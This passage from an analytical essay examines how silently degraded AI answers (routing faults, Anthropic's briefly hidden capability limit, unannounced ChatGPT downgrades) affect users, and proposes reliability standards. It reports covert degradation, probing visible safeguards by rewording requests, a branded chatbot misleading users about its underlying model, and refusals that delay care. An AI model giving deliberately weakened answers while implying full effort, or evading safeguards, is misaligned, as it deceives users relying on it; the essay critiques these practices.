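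Gizmodo and The Decoder also described the withdrawal as the loss of a safety feature, because the router had sent conversations with people in distress to reasoning models. But the release notes show that OpenAI had already started sending such conversations to a fast model, GPT-5 Instant, in October, saying that this model now handled them as well as the reasoning models did.

On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the reasoning time on two of ChatGPT's settings because users seemed to prefer faster answers. It accidentally reduced the "Extended" setting for paying users as well, and didn't restore it until 4 February. This mistake affected people who had asked for more reasoning, presumably because they thought their questions were difficult or important.

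OpenAI has since largely stopped switching individual users between models automatically. In June 2026, ChatGPT could still switch from its fast model to a reasoning one, sometimes without showing the switch, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. It also moved Plus and Go subscribers to a smaller model after 160 messages in three hours. In August, OpenAI announced unlimited text chats and a "Think" button for free and Go users. In September, it ended automatic switching to reasoning for Plus and the more expensive Pro plan, except for safety reasons. Since October, free and Go users have had a model called GPT-6 Luna, while Plus subscribers have had GPT-6 Sol.

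The "Think" button helps people who know when to press it. When deciding whether an ailment can wait, Rakesia Wilson would have to recognise that her question was difficult before she saw an answer.

### Telling a weak answer from a hard question

| Change | How long it lasted | What a user could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 30 days until the first fix | Worse answers, with no other sign |
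| Stray characters and code errors in Sonnet 4 | 8 days | Foreign characters or broken code |
| Lower default effort in Claude Code | 34 days | A notice, then less thorough work |
| Claude's earlier reasoning deleted | 15 days | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| Instruction to be brief | 4 days | Shorter answers |
| Less reasoning on ChatGPT's "Extended" setting | 25 days | Faster answers |

The stray characters were the easiest fault to recognise and probably the least dangerous for someone making a decision, since few people would act on advice that suddenly switched to another alphabet. Shorter or faster answers could look like improvements. A weak answer from the wrong server looked like any other answer, so a user who found it unhelpful could reasonably have blamed the difficulty of the question.

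Programmers are unusually well placed to tell when an assistant's answers have got worse, because they can run the code and many keep logs of what the tool did. To have a good chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 90% to 70%, a user would need about 60 scored answers from before it and 60 from after. Detecting a drop of three percentage points would take about 1,800 of each. Laurenzo had thousands of sessions to analyse, but someone who asks once for a retirement plan has a single answer and may not be able to score it for 20 years.

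Users were the first to report the problem in both Claude episodes, and those who could show that quality had fallen were mostly experts with a lot of data. If these users and the provider needed weeks to establish this, people who ask about their health or savings would probably take longer, or never notice. Asking again in a new conversation could have avoided the wrong server and would have avoided the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, but it would not have changed the lower effort level.

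Late discovery also limits what a user can do about a bad plan. LeadDev noted that Anthropic's report came about seven weeks after the first change. A business owner who used Cowork to plan an expansion in early March could have signed a lease before learning that the plan might need rechecking.

Neither the companies' reports nor the news coverage measured how these drops affected users' plans or results. The harm could have been small, since the choice of model made little difference to users' decisions in the Oxford medical study, but it could have been large for someone who followed a long plan without checking each step. To find out, a provider would have to compare the later results of people who happened to get the weaker version with those of similar people who didn't. The routing fault of August 2025 created two such groups, but Anthropic's report covers only the quality of the answers.

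## When a provider limited answers on purpose

The weaker answers in Claude Code and ChatGPT came from faults or from attempts to save time and money. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would deliberately weaken some of Claude's answers, and that users would not see when this happened. Within two days it decided to let users see this, but it kept the limit on answers.

### Claude Fable 5, 9 to 12 June 2026

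Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes it as more capable than any model the company had made generally available. It was also good enough at hacking and biology to be dangerous, so Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. When a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy Claude's abilities into another model, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

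A fourth restriction appeared only on page 13 of the system card, a 319-page document about the model's safety and abilities, and not in the announcement. It applied to "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, such as designing the chips that train them. Anthropic has since rewritten that page, but Willison (2026) copied the original wording on 10 June in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer the request itself instead of handing it to another model, but Anthropic would alter the request or adjust the model to make the answer less effective.

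Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. For some customers, that could have been a large share of their requests. If 0.1% of organizations were affected and they sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would have got weakened answers. If they sent ten times the average, about 3% would have. Anthropic didn't say how much weaker the answers would be. In the original paragraph, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic also said that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests".

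The original wording ruled out a quiet switch to a weaker model, but some news reports, including Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, described the hidden safeguard that way.

Researchers began objecting within hours, according to Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called it "secret sabotage". Anthropic reversed the policy late on 10 June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. A spokesperson apologised and said the company had "made the wrong tradeoff".

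The 11 June revision of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes only the visible fallback, apart from a short passage about the version it replaced. Users of Claude's apps now see which model answered. Developers using the API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged for another model to take over.

On 12 June, Anthropic suspended all access to Fable 5 because of a US government export-control directive, so the hidden safeguard could have affected users for at most three days.

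### Why Anthropic hid the limit

The critics disagreed with Anthropic about whether to restrict this kind of help at all and whether to do it secretly. The reversal settled only the disagreement about secrecy.

Anthropic imposed the restriction mainly because it worried that Claude might speed up other developers who were building equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but the developers it worried about most were the most likely to ignore the terms. The company later also cited national security. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the safeguards stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their own chips.

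Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group fast.ai, replied that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research, so the restriction would widen its lead without stopping the frontier from advancing. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep rivals from using Fable 5 this way, even if some were commercial, but should never have done so secretly.

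*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's technical argument for secrecy. Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a forbidden request until the notice stops appearing, which shows them where the boundary is. To prevent this, the provider has to block more requests near the forbidden topic, including more harmless ones. A hidden safeguard gives no such signal, so it can be narrower. Anthropic said this had let it release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests flagged by mistake).

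The visible safeguards caught some harmless requests. On 10 June, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded to Opus 4.8, although the same question worked normally a day later. When Anthropic made the fourth safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives.

But a hidden limit can still be detected. A rival laboratory could test Fable 5 on problems whose answers the laboratory already knew, see where the model did unexpectedly badly, and reword its requests. A student with one question couldn't do this, so secrecy would have worked best against the people Anthropic had least reason to slow down. It would still have made evasion slower and more expensive for everyone else.

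Lambert also asked, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it had for the other topics. Anthropic said that a robust visible safeguard takes time to build. But within two days of the release it announced a visible one, with more false positives. It could presumably have launched with that version or released the model later.

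Mowshowitz points out that every AI company already suppresses some kinds of answer in ways users can't see, for example by training models to avoid sexual content. But that training changes the model for everybody, so outsiders test the same model that other people use. Fable 5's hidden safeguard depended on the request, so a researcher measuring how well the model handled AI research might have measured the safeguard without knowing it. Critics worried that this would make such tests unreliable.

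### What a hidden limit could cost a researcher

The critics' main worry was that someone would act on a deliberately weakened answer. The following example is hypothetical.

Suppose a university researcher has an idea for training language models with less computing power, and thinks the idea has a 40% chance of being sound. She spends three weeks building a test with Fable 5's help. If the model helps at full strength, a sound idea passes the test 90% of the time. If a safeguard has flagged her by mistake, the code has subtle flaws and a sound idea passes only 50% of the time. An unsound idea passes 10% of the time in both cases.

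The test fails, and she has to decide whether to give up. The chance that her idea is sound after all is:

With full-strength help: (0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 7%

With weakened help: (0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 27%

She thinks she had full-strength help, so she believes the first figure, 7%. Suppose a second two-week test with different tools would settle the question, and a sound idea would save her 20 weeks of work. The second test is worth doing only if the chance that the idea is sound is more than 10%, so she gives up. At 27%, the test would have saved her more than three weeks on average, even after subtracting the two weeks it takes.

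Of 100 researchers in her position, 40 have sound ideas. The test would wrongly fail four of those ideas with full-strength help and 20 with weakened help. Weakened help would therefore cause 16 more researchers to lose a good idea without ever finding out why.

If the researcher worked for a rival laboratory, this loss would be what Anthropic wanted. Covert degradation slows people down because they trust the answer, including people the safeguard flags by mistake. The harm to innocent users therefore depends almost entirely on how often the safeguard flags them, so Anthropic had good reason to keep it narrow.

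It is also hard to weaken a model in one area without affecting its other abilities. According to the revised system card, early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, the version of the same model that Anthropic gives to vetted partners. Anthropic recorded the failures because they came with apparent signs of distress, and it reports that the version it launched didn't increase those signs. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show how well the model reasoned about other things.

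No one has identified a researcher who lost time this way. That is only weak evidence that none did, because anyone affected wouldn't have known. But three days is very little time for a project to go wrong.

A hidden limit also affects people whose answers are never weakened, because they have to wonder whether an odd-looking answer was. Suppose 5% of ordinary answers and half of weakened ones look odd. If 0.03% of a user's answers are weakened, the chance that an odd-looking answer is one of them is about 0.3%, so the user should treat it as an ordinary mistake. In an organization where 30% of answers are weakened, the chance is about 81%. Users who don't know which group they are in can't tell whether to ignore an odd answer or start again with another model.

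Mowshowitz thinks this made the policy a mistake. He argues that openly downgrading ten times as many requests would do far less damage than leaving many people to suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looks strange.

### Refusal, visible fallback and covert degradation

A provider that doesn't want to give its best answer can refuse, hand the request to a weaker model and tell the user, or secretly weaken the answer. The choice matters to the user because it affects what they can do next.

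The baker planning a second shop makes 41,000 on average with an assistant that is right 90% of the time. The table shows what she makes if the provider decides to give her advice from a weaker model instead, assuming that model is right 70% of the time.

| Provider's response | What she can do next | If she can hire a good consultant for 5,000 | If she has nobody else to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Ask someone else or decide alone | 36,000 | 10,000 |
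| Visible fallback | Use the weaker answer, check it more carefully or ask someone else | 36,000 | 23,000 |
| Covert degradation | Nothing different, because she doesn't know | 23,000 | 23,000 |

The visible fallback is at least as good as either alternative in both situations. Refusal is as good if she can get advice elsewhere, but it is the worst of the three if she can't, as is the case for many people who can't afford a professional.

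The table assumes that each response would affect the same people, but Anthropic argued that it wouldn't. Suppose 100,000 bakers ask about a second shop, and all of them could hire the consultant. A hidden safeguard wrongly weakens 30 answers, which costs those bakers 18,000 each, or 540,000. A visible safeguard wrongly triggers ten times as often and sends 300 bakers to the consultant, which costs them 5,000 each, or 1.5 million. On these figures, the visible safeguard does less harm only if it triggers less than 3.6 times as often as the hidden one. If the bakers had nobody else to ask, any increase in false positives would make the visible safeguard worse.

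But this leaves out the bakers who hear about the hidden safeguard and stop trusting their assistant. If only 200 of the other 99,970 hire the consultant needlessly, they spend 1 million in total, which makes the hidden safeguard the more expensive one. Nobody has measured how many users would react like this, or how much wider a visible safeguard has to be. Given the speed and size of the backlash, 200 in 100,000 is probably not a high estimate, at least among AI researchers.

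A notice is also more useful if people know how much weaker the substitute is. The gap between Fable 5 and its substitute, Opus 4.8, varies a great deal by task. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming problems, Fable 5 solved 80% and Opus 4.8 solved 69%. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, another programming test, Fable 5 scored 29% and Opus 4.8 scored 13%. Someone with a routine task could reasonably accept the substitute, while someone with a very hard one might do better to wait or look elsewhere. The notice names the substitute, but users have to work out for themselves how much weaker it is on their task.

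Fallbacks can affect medical questions too. At launch, Anthropic had Fable 5 hand most requests related to biology and chemistry to another model, and the protein question shows how broadly the classifier could apply that category. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, Mythos 5 scored 66.0 and Opus 4.8 scored 56.9. A user whose health question triggered the fallback would probably have got a somewhat worse answer, but would have seen that another model had written it.

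Users can easily miss the notice when an agent does the work. In Anthropic's run of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well models complete computer tasks by typing commands, 21% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safeguard, and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. A person who comes back hours later to a finished plan may not check which model made each decision.

### ChatGPT subscribers and the smaller model

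In July and August 2026, people who paid for ChatGPT began to complain that a smaller model was answering their questions. On 6 August, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider to choose how much reasoning GPT-5.6 Sol used for each response, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), so these users had often explicitly asked for a slower and better answer.

Most of the evidence is on OpenAI's forum. In a long thread of complaints, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, subscribers reported that they had selected GPT-5.6 Pro and that ChatGPT still displayed that name. But the technical data sent to their browsers with the answers listed GPT-5.5-mini as the model that had handled the request. They said they had seen no notice or warning about a usage limit. One had first complained to customer support on 10 July.

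Several people independently found the same model name in the same field, which is much better evidence than a feeling that answers had got worse. It isn't conclusive, because OpenAI hadn't publicly explained what the field meant. One of the subscribers asked the company to explain it. Another subscriber gave ChatGPT the same difficult prompt on five settings and ranked the answers without knowing which was which. Pro came last, behind even the fastest setting. This fits the complaint, but it was only one prompt, and Pro would come last one time in five even if all five settings were equally good.

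OpenAI eventually replied in the same thread. It wrote that it had "worked on improving this behaviour", and that it might temporarily limit access to some models "based on account activity", even for paying subscribers. It declined to give details of the checks and closed the thread.

OpenAI's *Troubleshooting model feature access* lists several reasons for limiting access, including a possible breach of the terms of service, and says that suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins "may prompt a temporary downgrade". It says users "may" receive a notification. OpenAI's *Why am I receiving a suspicious activity alert?* says that alerts can affect access to features and don't necessarily mean the user has done anything wrong.

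OpenAI has confirmed that it sometimes restricts paying customers' access to models on purpose. It has not confirmed that it did this to the people who complained, or that it deliberately didn't notify them. If it did both, that would be covert degradation, and it would affect ordinary subscribers with any kind of question, not just people building language models.

Some of the downgrades may have been accidental. In *August 26 Update*, a forum user wrote that OpenAI had acknowledged and fixed a fault that moved about 3% of Pro and Thinking requests to GPT-5.5-mini. The user didn't link to OpenAI's statement, so the figure is second-hand. If the fault had affected 3% of requests at random, someone who sent 20 in a day would have had a 46% chance of getting at least one downgraded answer. But a random fault wouldn't have downgraded the same person almost every time for weeks, as several subscribers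 described. Either the fault affected some accounts far more than others, or those subscribers had a different problem.

The reports in *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch* give some support to both a fault and a deliberate restriction. One user noticed that the routing had returned to normal on 26 August, which would fit a repair. Another had silent downgrades for about four days before a banner warned of suspicious activity on the account, which looks more like a security restriction with a late notice. This user denied sharing the account and had followed the banner's instructions without success.

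OpenAI may have a good reason to keep its checks secret. If it explained exactly what triggers them, people who share accounts or resell access could avoid them, much as Anthropic feared that people would probe a visible safeguard. But OpenAI could keep the trigger secret and still show which model had answered. Naming the model would tell an account thief very little, since the thief could already find a model name in the data sent to the browser.

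Honest customers would learn much more from it. One subscriber in the first thread suspected the account, then the payment method, and reported spending $500 in a month on new subscriptions and a new account to get the Pro model back. The downgrades continued on the new subscriptions.

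## What a reliability standard for decision support could require

A reliability standard is a set of requirements that providers either promise or are legally required to meet. One requirement could be that ChatGPT clearly show which model wrote each answer, so that subscribers would at least know when a smaller model had advised them. That would not help a patient whose assistant is working normally and tells them that an emergency can wait. A standard should deal with both problems, so it makes sense to start with the harms to users and look for a requirement that would help prevent each one.

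### Six harms and how to test for them

| Harm | What a standard could require | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Clear instructions on what to do now if a problem may be urgent | Urgent cases, including ones that look mild at first, with needless alarms counted too |
| Distortion | Advice that fits the user's own facts and aims | Change one important fact and see whether the advice changes; compare people's choices with and without the assistant |
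| False confidence | Confidence that matches accuracy, and a willingness to answer "I don't know" | Calibration, and how often the assistant guesses when it doesn't know |
| Better advice never sought | A notice when a weaker model answers, and a referral when a question needs an expert | Measure how many users notice, and how many then look for better help |
| Unequal harm across users | Acceptable results for the users who do worst | Separate scores by language, price plan and skill |
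| Shared errors across users | Advice that differs when users' situations call for it | Ask one question on behalf of many different users and count the errors they share |

A test of whether an assistant delays urgent care needs to include less dramatic emergencies as well as textbook ones. In the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health recognised every textbook emergency but did badly on the others, so a provider could pass by testing only textbook cases. The test also needs to count needless alarms, because otherwise an assistant could pass by sending everyone to hospital.

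Helming and Marsh's *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* recommends a "swap test" for distortion. The user repeats a question with a different concern or audience and checks whether the recommendation changes. In their example, a chatbot recommends charging drivers as the best way to reduce traffic, but recommends more public transport once the question mentions low-income commuters. The guidelines are for politicians and officials, but anyone can use the test.

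That change may be reasonable, since someone who cares about low-income commuters may need different advice. A standard therefore needs two kinds of swap. The advice should change when a relevant fact changes, such as the rent on the baker's second shop, but not when the only change is which way she is leaning. In the study of "trendslop", detailed descriptions of companies changed the models' strategic recommendations only modestly, which suggests that the models would do badly on the first kind of swap.

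Swap tests don't show what people do with the advice, so providers would also need to run occasional experiments, like Conlon and Schwardmann's, that compare the choices of people with and without an assistant.

Marcoccia and colleagues found that people who can ask an AI seldom admit that they don't know. A notice or referral helps only if it leads some of these people to look elsewhere, so a standard would need to test for that as well as check that the notice or referral appears.

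Average results can hide unequal harm, as they did in Kenya. A provider can easily test its assistant in each language it offers, even though it can't see its users' profits. De la Fuente and colleagues used this kind of test to find the gap between English and Spanish answers about voting.

To test for shared errors, a provider could write a hundred versions of the baker's question, each with different costs and customers, and have experts judge the assistant's answers. The provider should then count how many bakers get the same wrong answer. Identical answers alone don't show a shared error, because one strategy may suit most of the bakers. Helming and Marsh advise organisations to treat similar answers from several people's chatbots as "shared influence", not as agreement.

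### Measuring confidence and consistency

An assistant that doesn't know an answer can admit it or guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a test called AA-Omniscience to measure how often models guess. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

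These differences are large, but a lower rate of guessing doesn't always mean fewer wrong answers. Suppose one assistant answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on 60% of the rest, while another answers only 50 correctly and guesses wrong on 20% of the rest. The first gives six wrong answers and the second gives ten. A standard should therefore limit both the rate of guessing and the number of wrong answers. AA-Omniscience tests facts, and a model that admits it doesn't know a date may still be overconfident about a business plan.

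Many tests reward guessing, because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A standard could subtract c points for each wrong answer. An answer with a probability p of being right would then score p − c(1 − p) on average, so the assistant should answer only if:

p > c / (1 + c)

An assistant that loses one point for a wrong answer should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and one that loses nine points should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. The penalty could be low for a question about restaurants and high for one about the dose of a medicine.

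Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A calibrated assistant is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% sure. Testers usually sort answers into groups by stated confidence, then calculate:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between average confidence and accuracy)

An assistant's confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still not help users decide which answers to check. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time and says it is 80% sure of every answer. Its calibration error is zero, but users can't tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. A second assistant is 95% sure of half its answers and 65% sure of the rest, and both figures match how often it is right. It has the same overall accuracy and calibration error as the first, but a user who checks only the less confident half will cover seven of every eight mistakes.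 ChatGPT Health was much more like the first assistant, since its stated confidence was almost the same whether it was right or wrong. A standard should therefore test whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, as well as whether it matches accuracy on average.

Assistants usually express confidence in words, which makes it harder to measure. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. Testers can still count how often answers containing "I think" or "it might be" are right, and compare that rate with the rate for answers without such phrases.

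OpenAI has also used a simple consistency test, called "4/4 reliability" in its *Model Release Notes*, which gives a model credit for a question only if it answers correctly in all four attempts. Suppose two assistants are each right in 90% of attempts. One always gets the same 90% of questions right, so it scores 90%. The other has a 90% chance of being right on every question each time, so it scores only about 66% (0.9⁴). Whether a user of the second assistant gets good advice depends on luck, as it did for the two people in the Oxford medical study who described the same headache and got opposite advice.

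Providers should also repeat such tests over time, using the same app and settings as their users. They would need separate results for each price plan and each group of servers, because a fault like the misrouting of Claude requests in August 2025 hardly changes the overall average. Consistency is only useful alongside accuracy, since an assistant that always gives the same bad advice would score very well on consistency.

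### What providers have promised

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document Anthropic uses in training, directly addresses covert degradation. It says Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear how it is falling short, though it can keep its reasons to itself. Claude shouldn't deliberately give a worse answer while implying that this is its best.

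Under the constitution, Claude should also, by default, always be willing to tell people what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere, and should refer them to emergency services if a life is at risk. Companies that build products on Claude can't switch these defaults off. Claude should also convey no more confidence than it has. Askell and colleagues consider it a failure if Claude gives a poor medical, legal or financial answer because it is too cautious. They warn that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

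OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes of a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It wants its models to state uncertainty more explicitly when a mistake could cause serious harm, and not to change a factual answer to please the user. In August 2026, it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec.

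The Model Spec's rule against lying is only a default, which other instructions can override. In one example, a company has built a chatbot called Fred on GPT-4 and doesn't want its customers to know. When a user asks whether Fred runs on GPT-4, OpenAI approves of the answer "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." Someone who takes financial advice from Fred could ask a sensible question about its quality and get a misleading reply. OpenAI holds its own products to a higher standard. It promises to be open when it significantly adapts its models' behaviour, and in October 2025 it promised that ChatGPT would continue to tell users which model was active if they asked.

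These documents describe the companies' aims, so a standard would also need to measure how often the models comply. OpenAI has begun to do this. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, report that compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The tests cover the whole Model Spec, including style and dangerous requests, so the rates don't show how well the models follow the parts that matter most for advice.

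### Promises about the model and changes around it

*Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research organisation Forethought, points out a gap in these promises, starting from the hidden limit on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had trained Claude not to secretly give deliberately weakened answers, but the limit worked at inference time, while the model was answering a request. When a classifier flagged a request, Anthropic could rewrite the prompt, push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction or apply a small set of extra weights. Claude could therefore honestly do its best and still give the user a worse answer.

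Such changes are much harder to detect than a change to training goals. A company could switch them on and off quickly, or apply them only to one political party or even one person. Forethought also worries that once companies can alter answers this way, governments could press them to do it.

Forethought wants companies to pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that alter or weaken answers only when certain conditions are met. Employees should feel free to blow the whistle if a company breaks the pledge. Companies would also have to disclose any permitted interventions prominently. Prominence matters because Anthropic did disclose the Fable 5 limit, but only in the system card.

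The other main proposal is a "system spec", which would describe how the whole product behaves, including the classifiers and instructions around the model. Alternatively, a company could declare that its existing document applies equally to the model and to how the company deploys it. Forethought accepts that such promises are fairly weak protection by themselves, and thinks outside verification should eventually follow.

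The pledge would have covered Fable 5, but not most of the other cases of degraded advice. The Claude faults of August 2025 were accidents, and Anthropic announced the lower default effort in Claude Code. To cover these cases, a system spec would have to include performance as well as behaviour. For example, it could list which models may answer a question, how much reasoning each subscription plan gets and when a fallback applies. It could also give each version's scores on the same set of decisions. A provider would then have to update the scores whenever it changed one of these settings.

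An outside auditor would need to see the provider's logs and the software that decides how to handle each request, because testing through an ordinary subscription could easily miss a hidden limit. Anthropic expected its hidden limit to affect 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, an auditor who sent 1,000 randomly chosen requests would have had only a 26% chance of triggering the limit at least once, and might not have recognised the weakened answer.

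### What the law covers

Whether existing laws apply mostly depends on what a product is for, what its maker claims about it or who uses it. They do much less to regulate whether a general-purpose assistant gives good advice.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that makes recommendations to health professionals, as long as they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves. Under the FDA's guidance on clinical decision support software, recommendations to patients don't qualify for this exemption, which makes sense because patients are less able to check the advice. But since the rules depend on intended use, a provider can argue that its general-purpose assistant isn't a medical device, even if many people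 ask it about their symptoms.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains something closer to a reliability standard. High-risk AI systems must be appropriately accurate and perform consistently throughout their lifetime. The high-risk category includes systems for judging whether people are creditworthy and for triaging emergency patients. It doesn't generally include an assistant that answers someone's questions about their own pension or career. For ordinary chatbots, the Act requires providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system.

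The duties of human advisers come much closer to what a standard for decision support would need. In Britain, a financial adviser must find out about a client's finances, aims and experience before recommending an investment, and must not make a personal recommendation without enough information. A similar rule might have helped the Kenyan milk seller, whose assistant suggested discounts without asking what his milk cost him. Investment advisers in the United States must act in their clients' best interest and disclose conflicts of interest.

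The American Bar Association's model rules, on which most US states base their own, require lawyers to be competent and to give candid advice. A lawyer can offer a limited service, but only if the limit is reasonable and the client gives informed consent. A similar rule for AI assistants would let a provider offer a weaker model or openly fall back to one, but not secretly degrade the assistant's advice. But these duties bind licensed professionals and generally don't apply to chatbot providers.

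Consumer protection law applies to providers, but mainly to what they claim. Dechert's *Artificial Advice, Real Liability* (2026), a law firm newsletter, cites a January 2025 Federal Trade Commission order that made DoNotPay, a company selling AI legal help, stop making certain claims about its service. In October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), they allege that the company misled people about ChatGPT's safety, and that the chatbot's agreeable design wins users' trust and can lead to harmful medical advice. No court has yet established these allegations.

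Such laws pose less risk to a provider that promises little about the quality of its advice, but they could give a clear public promise legal force. If a company pledged to tell users whenever a weaker model answered and then secretly broke the pledge, a regulator might be able to treat that as deception.

The original version of New York Senate Bill S7263 would have made companies liable if a chatbot gave "any substantive response, information, or advice" that only a licensed professional can lawfully give, and would have let users sue for damages. The Business Council of New York State's *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* objected that the bill would affect products that had never claimed to be a doctor or lawyer and had told users they were AI.

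The amended bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), is much narrower. It would ban companies from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional. Companies would have to tell users that they are talking to a chatbot, but doing so wouldn't protect them from liability. The state's attorney general could seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but the bill no longer gives users a right to sue. It went to the Senate's Rules Committee on 5 June 2026 and hadn't passed, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025).

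Neither version tests whether the advice is good. Under the amended bill, a chatbot could break the law by giving excellent advice as "Dr Smith", while one that gave terrible advice without claiming a licence would comply. Impersonation is worth banning because it makes people trust advice more than they should, but it is only one source of false confidence.

Recent chatbot laws have focused on children. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that New York has banned a dozen features of companion chatbots for users under 18, starting in January 2027. A California law signed in September 2026 requires chatbot developers to assess their products' risks to children and submit to an independent audit. It doesn't set a standard for advice to adults, but a similar audit could check how well an assistant handles urgent medical questions or retirement plans.

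### Objections to a standard

A standard could require a provider to test its assistant on ordinary people and hold it responsible for the average result, including the average for groups that tend to do badly. Drug trials similarly measure average effects among patients, some of whom forget to take their pills. Providers could object that they don't control what people do with advice. The evidence gives them some support, since the Kenyan owners got very different results from similar suggestions, and the choice of model made little difference to users in the Oxford study. But a standard based on averages would allow for this, because it wouldn't require a good result for every user.

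The objection does affect what a standard should emphasise. If people leave out important symptoms, requiring the assistant to ask better questions may help them more than requiring a more capable model. Organisations can also take some responsibility. Helming and Marsh recommend that one named person be responsible for how a chatbot influences a piece of work and keep a short record of what they accepted or challenged, which a colleague checks. That is reasonable for a company choosing a strategy, but far too much for Rakesia Wilson when she is deciding whether to see a doctor. Providers should have more responsibility for the quality of advice when users are less able to check it themselves.

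Another objection is Anthropic's argument that people can probe visible limits, so those limits have to block more harmless requests. This is a serious problem for requests about dangerous technology, but a much smaller one for most decision support, because someone asking about a pension has no forbidden answer to extract. A standard could require assistants to tell users about limits by default and allow hidden limits only for specific dangers, with an outside auditor checking how often innocent people trigger them.

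A standard can also reasonably allow cheaper assistants to be weaker, because reliability depends on what users have reason to expect. Requiring free and paid plans to be equally good would probably make the free plan more limited or end it, which would hurt people who have no other source of advice. Suppose a provider reports that its free assistant is right 75% of the time on a set of decisions and its paid one 90%. The free assistant meets the standard if it stays at 75%. The paid assistant fails if it falls to 75% for a week without notice, even though it is then no worse than the free one.

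Publishing a score for each plan would make this possible. Users also need to know when they move between levels during a conversation. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. Some requirements, such as recognising an emergency, should apply to every plan, because a free user with ketoacidosis needs treatment as quickly as a paying one.

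Notices about weaker models could easily turn into advertisements for better ones. OpenAI's Model Spec already forbids its models from pursuing sales as a goal. In one example, a user with little money wants quick coding hints and help with emails, and the approved answer is that the free plan may be enough. A standard could apply the same principle by requiring notices to state how much weaker the model is on the user's kind of question and to mention free alternatives, such as a public health line.

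The most worrying objection is that strict rules could lead assistants to refuse questions, which would delay care. Suppose 100 people with medical emergencies ask an assistant what to do. It tells 85 to get help immediately and 15 to wait, and they all follow its advice. If it had refused to answer and half of them had sought help anyway, 50 would have waited, 35 more than with its advice. An assistant that refused would still get a perfect score on a test that counted only wrong answers.

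New York's original bill could have led AI companies to stop their assistants from giving any substantive medical or legal advice, since that would be the safest response to liability for it. People who can't afford a professional would be the most likely to suffer.

A standard can avoid this by counting the harm a refusal can do and comparing the refusal with what the user would otherwise have done. In the example, refusing would score worse than answering. An assistant could also give a partial answer when it is uncertain. If it can't determine whether a headache is dangerous, it can still explain which symptoms need an ambulance and where to get advice that day.
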